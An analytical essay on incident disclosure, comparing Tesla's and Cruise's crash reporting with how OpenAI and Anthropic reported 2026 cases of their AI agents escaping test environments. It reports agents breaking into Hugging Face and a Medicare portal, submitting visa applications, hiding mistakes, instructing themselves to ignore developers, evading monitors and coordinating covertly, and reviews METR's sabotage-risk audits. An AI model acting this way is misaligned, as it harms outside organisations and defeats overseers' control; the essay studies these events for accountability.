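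The remote-operator crashes are the best evidence that outsiders needed the narratives. The public fields for the barricade crash list the automated system as engaged, the type of driver or operator as "None", and the object struck as fixed. A reader would reasonably conclude that the software had driven into the barricade. In the narrative, Tesla explained that the safety monitor had asked for help, and that a remote operator had taken control and driven straight into it. Redacting the narrative made the software look worse and hid a safety problem with remote operation.

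### Crash reports since the release

Tesla has continued to publish narratives for its robotaxi crashes. In July 2026, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described four new reports, including one in which a remote operator drove into a tree stump. It was the third such crash, but the first that Tesla coded as remote operation in its filing. Tesla's wording was still gentle, describing the car as "being supported remotely out of the dead end road" when it went onto a grassy slope.

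By September's data release, five of 36 robotaxi reports involved crashes under remote operators, according to *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, UA.News' summary of Electrek's analysis. The two latest happened at about 1 mph or less. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so outsiders can't tell whether five is a high number. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software rather than drive the car. The one exception is that trained staff can move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, which Waymo said they had done only in training.

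Published narratives also help readers check a company's claims. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. In September, a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders on board, and one later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The two accounts may be consistent because Tesla's claim excludes trips with a safety monitor, but Tesla's description of the crash doesn't mention whether a monitor was present.

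Tesla still redacts its driver-assistance reports. Its new Cybercab, designed as a robotaxi, appears in both sets of federal crash data because some of the cars carry test drivers who supervise the system. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* and AutoGuide describe eight crashes, four in each set.

| | Automated-driving reports | Driver-assistance reports |
|---|---|---|
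| Cybercab crashes | 4 | 4 |
| Highest speed before impact | 5 mph | 53 mph |
| Crashes with injuries | 0 | 2, both minor |
| Narratives | Published | Redacted |

The public can therefore read about a Cybercab driving into a water-filled pothole but not about one hitting a car on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla also redacts reports about cars that customers already own, so although it might argue that tests of unreleased software are more sensitive, that would not explain all of its redactions.

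Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* counts nearly 4,000 reports of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, about 85% of all such reports. Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla's large share doesn't prove that its system is more dangerous. Its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than other companies' customers do, and NHTSA warns that companies whose cars transmit more data may learn of more crashes.

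One such report, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-10653*, describes a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025. The car was travelling at 69 mph on a highway in clear weather and collided with a passenger car. The injury field reads "Unknown", and the narrative is blank.

Electrek has used the unredacted fields to identify some of the fatal crashes. It converts the time in a report to local time, then looks for news coverage of a fatal crash at that time and place involving a matching vehicle. By 15 October 2026 it had matched nine reports to crashes whose original coverage didn't mention driver assistance. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry hit a Tesla that had stopped in a motorway lane, killing its driver, and state troopers couldn't explain why the car had stopped. Tesla had reported that driver assistance was engaged. A similar crash killed a driver in Mesa, Arizona. Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's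 driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons in both cases.

These matches don't show that the software caused the deaths. A driver may have pressed the accelerator or switched the system off during the 30 seconds before impact. The redacted narratives might show whether either happened, but readers can't infer their contents from the 17 released crashes, which were mild. The robotaxis in those crashes were mostly moving slowly through city streets and car parks, while many of the crashes that remain redacted happened at high speed.

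Tesla withholds other safety information. NHTSA sent the company 21 questions about how the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information.

### The federal audit and the objections

NHTSA can read the details that are redacted from public crash reports, but late reporting limits what it can read. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

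NHTSA's letter to Tesla the next month, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 reports with possible delays. The agency asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, since the reporting deadline runs from that date. It had also received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes the company never reported, so it asked for a list of those crashes. Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to reply. In October 2026, Electrek still described the company as under investigation.

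Consumer Reports (2026) objected to the redactions in May, telling NHTSA that narratives help researchers and the public understand how crashes happen. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments. It promised to keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims but left the order unchanged. It also said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

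In a letter dated 16 June, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla had already released the robotaxi narratives by then, so the complaint applied only to driver-assistance reports, and even those have some public fields. The senators' stronger point was that NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a confidentiality claim but didn't seem to be using that power against Tesla.

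The senators also accused Tesla of promoting its technology with misleading statistics. Tesla's safety figures count a crash only if the software was active within five seconds of impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a collision, the crash would appear in the federal data but not in Tesla's figures. The senators wanted NHTSA to collect mileage so that outsiders could calculate crash rates. The agency had already declined, describing the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies.

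### Why Tesla's share price can't settle the question

No published study appears to have measured how Tesla's share price reacted to the release of the 17 narratives, and a reliable measurement would be almost impossible. Suppose Tesla's abnormal return typically varies by about 3% a day. Researchers usually look for a movement about twice that size before they rule out chance:

2 × 3% = 6%

For a company worth $1 trillion, a 6% movement is $60 billion. Details of 17 mostly minor crashes are very unlikely to be worth that much to investors.

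The date of the news is also uncertain. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the updated barricade report gives March 2026 as its submission date, about two months before Electrek noticed the release. If researchers allowed three trading days for the news to spread, they would need to see a larger share price movement, of about 10%.

An average over 12 monthly releases, with a one-day window for each, would reveal a consistent effect of about 1.7%. But most of those releases would contain new crashes as well as newly readable text, so the average wouldn't isolate the effect of lifting redactions. Other companies can't provide more cases, because Tesla was the only robotaxi operator with fully redacted narratives to release. Investors had also read Tesla's risk factors about driver-assistance crashes, so they may already have expected some bad news.

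### What Cruise left out in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), withheld the fact that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and did not mark the omission. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

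Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played a video that included the dragging, but didn't point it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that connection problems had at times kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only footage that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video.

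Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, filed under the same order that covers Tesla, described a Cruise car hitting a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it. They left out that the car then dragged her, which was the part of the crash that Cruise's software had caused by itself. Someone reading the reports would have thought that the car had stopped after hitting her.

On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless trips across the US two days later, then recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

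In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which also oversees robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It paid another $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

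The omission didn't cause all of that loss. The dragging would have been a serious safety failure even if Cruise had reported it immediately, and GM blamed its withdrawal on the cost of expanding and on growing competition. But the suspension kept Cruise from carrying passengers in its most important market, and regulators had less reason to trust its assurances. These consequences can matter far more than a fine to a company that needs permission to operate.

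If Cruise had described the dragging and marked the narrative as confidential, the public would have seen a blank, as it did with Tesla, but NHTSA would have had the full account and could have investigated at once. Tesla's redactions were visible from the start, so journalists, senators and a consumer group knew what to ask for. Cruise's reports gave officials no sign that anything was missing. Officials discovered the omission because there was a video. A safety regulator can't count on having comparable evidence when an AI developer reports an incident on its own servers.

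## What developers told governments and the public about the 2026 incidents

AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into or misused other organisations' computer systems several times in 2026, mostly during training and testing. The evidence was usually in the developers' own logs, so the affected organisations often did not know until a developer told them.

The table traces four of these incidents. The notification delay leaves out any time before the developer found the incident.

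| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were behind it | 1 day to the public |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | The agency on 10 September; the public on 24 September | At least 29 days to the agency and 43 to the public |
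| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | Unclear | The public on 30 July | Unclear; three to four months after the earliest event |
| An Anthropic test model sent visa applications to the US State Department | Once in May, 19 times in August | Late September | The public by 17 October | Under a month to the public |

### Hugging Face and the German wiki

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents, which had escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to its later technical report, OpenAI had identified them as the likely attackers only on 20 July.

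That is the shortest delay in the table, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public, and people were looking for whoever was responsible. The case is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would report a break-in that nobody else had noticed.

OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. By the end of July it had found that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The news site CTech counted four affected accounts across four additional companies, one of which, Modal, had publicly confirmed that it was affected. OpenAI published its full technical report in August. Representative Casar's office wrote to the company that the incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested".

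Early reports of a break-in are often wrong about its size, so the growing numbers don't prove that OpenAI hid anything in July. This is also why later updates matter. The EU's Code of Practice requires them, but California doesn't.

OpenAI was slower to talk about a separate case, in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developer didn't intend, and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. How OpenAI classified an event therefore affected how soon outsiders heard about it.

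### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending hacked into the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

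The email arrived 83 days after the breach. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days, but that combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

Staff at Services Australia first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6pm that day, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 34 days could have used it, though the released account contains no indication that anyone did.

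After OpenAI's email, the government took another 14 days to tell the public about the breach. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

Some officials worried that OpenAI would go public first. A member of the responsible minister's staff had read about the company's new disclosure policy and asked whether it covered this breach. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, later replied that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The agency was still searching its logs and fixing its software, so it had good reason to want a short delay. But an affected organisation may also want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind a request to delay.

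Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*, published by The Business Times, that an OpenAI agent had breached at least four Australian government websites.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It later described the break-ins to investors in its prospectus. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all reported similar incidents months after they happened.

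Another set of incidents, which Anthropic had found in late September, became public in October. One of its test models had submitted nonimmigrant visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of the applications, and the model didn't compromise the department's systems. In RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Polish broadcaster RMF adds that a model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing.

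Anthropic notified the State Department and published a report confirming several incidents in which its models had misused outside systems. The report didn't name the systems, so readers couldn't tell from it that one belonged to the US government. The details about the visa form came from a State Department official.

Developers usually leave out names to protect an organisation while it fixes a flaw. That reason is weaker when a model has filled in a form that anyone can use. Officials might still have wanted time to block automated applications, but once they had done so, naming the website would have given applicants and other agencies useful information at little risk.

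### OpenAI's publication policy

On 16 September, about two weeks after the wiki posts became news, OpenAI announced a policy for publishing cases of misalignment. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to public use. A case doesn't have to cause harm or be part of a pattern to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The policy therefore covers many near misses that California's law doesn't.

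Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to publish it and put it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Time limit for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and generally involves a third party | None |

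*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the limits on OpenAI's disclosures. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, and it can withhold details for legal or security reasons or to give the owner of a flawed system time to fix it. The slowest reporting track has no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* confirms.

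OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably would have too, because it also involved a third party. The policy thus sets firm limits for cases that stayed inside OpenAI but none for those most likely to have hurt someone else. That makes sense for publication, because publicizing a break-in within six days could expose a victim that hasn't yet fixed the problem. But OpenAI could still have set a deadline for telling the victim privately, which the six- and 12-day limits don't do.

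The policy also gives nobody outside OpenAI a say in which cases it publishes. Employees who disagree with reviewers' decision not to publish a case can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

OpenAI is still searching its old logs for incidents, and it lets each affected organisation it finds decide whether to be named, as its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, explained in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. If an organisation prefers to stay anonymous, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and did.

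This is fair to a company that did nothing to invite a break-in. In the invented incident, the freight company could keep its name out of the news, but its customers would have to rely on it to tell them that an agent had read their records. Researchers who wanted to check OpenAI's account would also have nobody to ask.

### Six published cases

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. In one, models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to a public website so that other agents could download it.

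The next table covers the other four, with dates from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, The Indian Express and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

| What the model did | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added stray instructions to summaries of its own work, including one to ignore its developer | 18 July | 9 August | 38 |
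| Told itself to hide mistakes from the user | During training | 9 July | 69 |
| Used a password-like key that someone had left exposed online, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 15 May | 25 May | 114 |
| Uploaded a data file to the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | 114 |

The quickest of these disclosures came 27 business days after discovery, more than double the new limit for a minor investigation. OpenAI hadn't promised to meet any limit when it found these incidents, so the time it takes to disclose the next ones will be a better measure of the policy. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes a passage in which the company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and said it had often waited until it could put several cases in one report or add them to a system card.

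The reports contain details that an anonymised annual total would omit. A developer reading about the workbook would learn that a faulty file system had encouraged the agents to look for a way round it, and could check its own file system. OpenAI said it had repaired the fault and later switched off live internet access during training.

OpenAI warned readers not to use the six cases to judge how often its models misbehave, but it did give a rate for one kind of behaviour. Its monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or other misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. The drop suggests an improvement if the monitors detected these instructions equally well in both models. Outsiders can learn more from rates like these than from a larger collection of individual cases.

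### Tens of thousands of other incidents

Ten days after OpenAI published its six cases, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had got around monitors and safeguards. That total is far larger than six, but Mother Jones's summary of the report explains that the companies provoke this behaviour in internal safety tests, and that most of the results are not known to have caused tangible harm.

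An incident total can mostly reflect how many tests a developer ran. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model will switch off its own monitoring. It builds a task that the model can finish only by doing so and runs it 10,000 times. If the model switches off the monitoring in 30% of the runs, the developer has 3,000 incidents, none of which affected anyone outside the company. A real break-in at a freight company would raise the total to 3,001.

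The two numbers also count different things. OpenAI's first report covers 27 altered summaries, and the Hugging Face breach counts as one incident although hundreds of agents took part. A single published case could account for thousands of entries in a log. Outsiders can't work out what share of real events the companies have published, because the total covers two developers and doesn't separate provoked behaviour from the rest.

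A more useful total would leave out the provoked cases and count only events in which a model reached a system its developer didn't intend it to reach. Developers could publish that number without naming any victim. Some events would still be hard to classify. For example, on 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said it didn't consider any of this a breach.

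### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell California about the Hugging Face breach. Of the three state reporting laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered whether the breach was a critical safety incident under the definition all three laws share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, so only the fourth, for models that deceive their developer, could apply, and an event must meet every part of that category.

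| What the definition requires | Why the breach might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | The test measured hacking skills in a closed environment and didn't plan for an attack on a real company | OpenAI had switched off safeguards and asked for offensive hacking |
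| It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a complex attack that no human had ordered | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

Later evidence has strengthened the case on deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The Korea Times has since reported that they did, and OpenAI has said that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels. A lawyer could still argue that the agents were hiding from Hugging Face's defences and not from OpenAI.

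The last requirement is the hardest to meet. An attack meant to find test answers does far less harm than the catastrophe the statute describes, though the same skills could arguably cause harm on that scale if used against a hospital or a power grid. The definition doesn't say how direct the connection to a catastrophe has to be, and no court appears to have decided.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and what the event implies about catastrophe before it knows whether to report. Often nobody can answer those questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even where nobody has been harmed. To keep the burden low, a developer could send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the emergency.

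Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it had alerted the affected companies, but California's four-item form doesn't cover any of this.

The EU's rules fit the breach better. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which requires it to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. For serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, the limit is 15 days. The agents compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, so this looks like a cybersecurity breach. If it was serious enough, and OpenAI became aware of it on 20 July, a report was due by 25 July. Whether limited access to private data makes a breach serious is debatable. The Next Web notes that the wiki posts don't clearly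 fit either category, since they caused no security breach and no measurable harm.

Reports under the Code are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. This is partly why the answer is unclear in the EU. In California, it is unclear because of the definition.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws already passed "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants legislators to expand them, since companies can end their voluntary disclosures at any time. Other laws may apply to the break-ins. The Next Web says 15 states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be preserved, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it.

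### The reasons for delay

OpenAI blames part of the delay on the volume of its records. After the Hugging Face breach, it began searching old logs for similar events, which is how it found the Medicare break-in. Lehane said the search covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI picked out material for people to examine. This helps explain why nearly eight weeks passed between the Medicare breach and 12 August, but not why OpenAI then waited another 29 days to send an email.

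Verification is a better explanation for those 29 days. Lehane said OpenAI contacts an organisation once it is confident that something happened, and that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to know immediately. A false alarm might lead an agency to take a public service offline unnecessarily. However, Services Australia confirmed the flaw within four days of seeing the email, and it could have started investigating a month earlier. A short warning, with a caveat that OpenAI might be wrong, would have let both sides investigate at the same time.

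OpenAI has largely conceded this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties immediately. Nine days later, Lehane still said that OpenAI gets in touch once it is confident. The two statements are compatible, since a company may be sure that a break-in happened before it knows the details, but without a deadline the company decides when it is sure enough.

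Companies also need to consider what the affected organisation wants. The organisation's wishes can justify a delay in telling the public, as they did for a few days in Australia, but only if the company has told the organisation about the incident.

OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that the company had signed one in the EU, though it accepted that this standard had a gap for the wiki posts. The lack of a standard is a fair excuse for not publishing odd behaviour in a training run, but a poor one for the Medicare delay, because telling the owner of a computer system about a security flaw is long-established practice. Lehane himself compared the norms he wants for AI incidents with those for software vulnerabilities.

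OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety requirements in the US in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane published it on 9 September, the same day in the US that OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter that day accusing it of taking steps that limited independent accountability and calling for mandatory outside audits.

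### What governments demanded

Australia responded first because it had the most obvious grievance. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had met none of these requirements. The government set up a task force to look for gaps in the law and check whether OpenAI had broken it, though officials thought a violation unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. OpenAI is helping it develop formal reporting procedures.

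On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert Singaporean organisations as soon as it was confident, but gave no time limit and said it was waiting to see whether the government would set one. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers incident response, among other subjects.

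The White House used the strongest language. Its Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, said that month that notifying people and repairing the harm was "not optional" and called it a national security duty. It demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic over the visa applications and other incidents, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. The statement didn't specify penalties, and UA.News notes that it didn't explain how anyone would monitor compliance.

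A statement from a task force doesn't create a legal duty. Jay Clayton, who heads this one, said on 17 October that it was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due on 1 February 2027. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary.

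None of these demands appears to have become binding. The Australian government was still planning its AI safety law for 2027 when it released the Medicare emails in late November, and Singapore had set no deadline as of mid-October. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January share California's definition, so a developer that found another Medicare breach after that could make the same argument that it had nothing to report.

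## Who checks the redactions in AI evaluation reports

Readers can't judge a passage they can't see, but an outside reviewer could read the full report, compare it with the public version and say publicly whether the missing passages change the conclusion. SEC staff did something similar for commercial contracts until 2019, which may be why investors tended to trust those redactions. For AI developers' system cards, outside evaluators have done most of this checking, with access granted by the developers.

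In the invented case, a reviewer could confirm that the only redaction in the system card was a freight company's name, which made no difference to the risk. But if the full text didn't mention the February break-ins either, the reviewer would need the developer's logs to find them.

How far readers can trust a review therefore depends on what the reviewer saw, who chose and paid the reviewer, and what the developer could cut from the review. It also depends on whether the reviewer could object in public and whether the review covered real incidents as well as tests.

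### Anthropic's rules for its own redactions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a "risk report" every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic may redact passages to comply with laws and contracts, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, and it doesn't rule out other reasons. It promises to mark every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

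At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Any of those employees could object if the public version were misleading. But they work for the company, so their silence gives outsiders only limited reassurance.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report is both "significantly redacted" and about a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has dramatically sped up AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the officer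 in charge of the policy, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request a review. The trust had not requested one for the August risk report when the blogger thezvi (2026) commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In a formal review, Anthropic can withhold text from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer assesses whether the stated reasons for the redactions are sound and fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement with Anthropic. Reviewers must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

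### What METR found behind the redactions

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first reviewed Anthropic's redactions in October 2025. The report it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against human intentions, and was written as practice for later risk reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

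Some of the hidden information mattered to METR's conclusions. It concerned how much more computing had effectively gone into training Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the details secret but asked it to summarise them. Readers of the final version learned that METR had received this evidence, so they at least knew what kind of information they were missing.

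METR's questions also uncovered a mistake. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure might teach a model to hide what it was doing. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only compared the full and redacted texts would not have caught the error, because it was in both.

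METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, with five redactions. Anthropic said that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR broadly agreed, though it noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would also have listed Anthropic's operational security as a reason for the public-safety redaction. METR thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside, but none of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

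Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately. METR did not assess whether the answers belonged in the public report, although it published a few of them itself. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives that might teach a model to seek power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows why checking redactions isn't enough. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic said that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR learned privately that one of them had never directly answered the question.

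Another problem with the survey was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the outcome 45% likely would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it impossible. METR called the report's own evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside the report.

Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews. It allowed both, and the only change was to make one point in the first less revealing. METR was free to say publicly that it was working on the reviews, so outsiders might have noticed if one had never appeared, though they might not have learned why. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

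The next risk report came out on 14 August. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two of the report's sections, published 67 and 83 days later, on 20 October and 5 November. Until then, readers had to judge those sections without METR's assessment. Anthropic's policy asks formal reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, though METR may have received it late or worked under different terms.

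METR's two reviews covered misaligned models and automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argues that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. For about eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats. METR lists no review of that section and said in the spring that it lacked expertise in such weapons. Anthropic's policy allows different organisations to review different sections, so another organisation could check this one.

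### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication.

The companies could also redact their non-public information or have METR remove their names from it. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing a bad result.

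METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It says the companies removed some interesting supporting details that didn't meet this standard. To preserve its working relationships, METR was also slow to contest redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant.

Money is less of a problem for METR's independence. Its standard policy is to refuse payment from developers for these assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still needs developers to give it access, and they can refuse next time.

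A list of the kinds of material removed from a report can help readers without revealing secrets. Sato, a METR staff member, gave one in an online comment about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which the model's system card also describes. METR had left out longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew what kinds of material it had left out.

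### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

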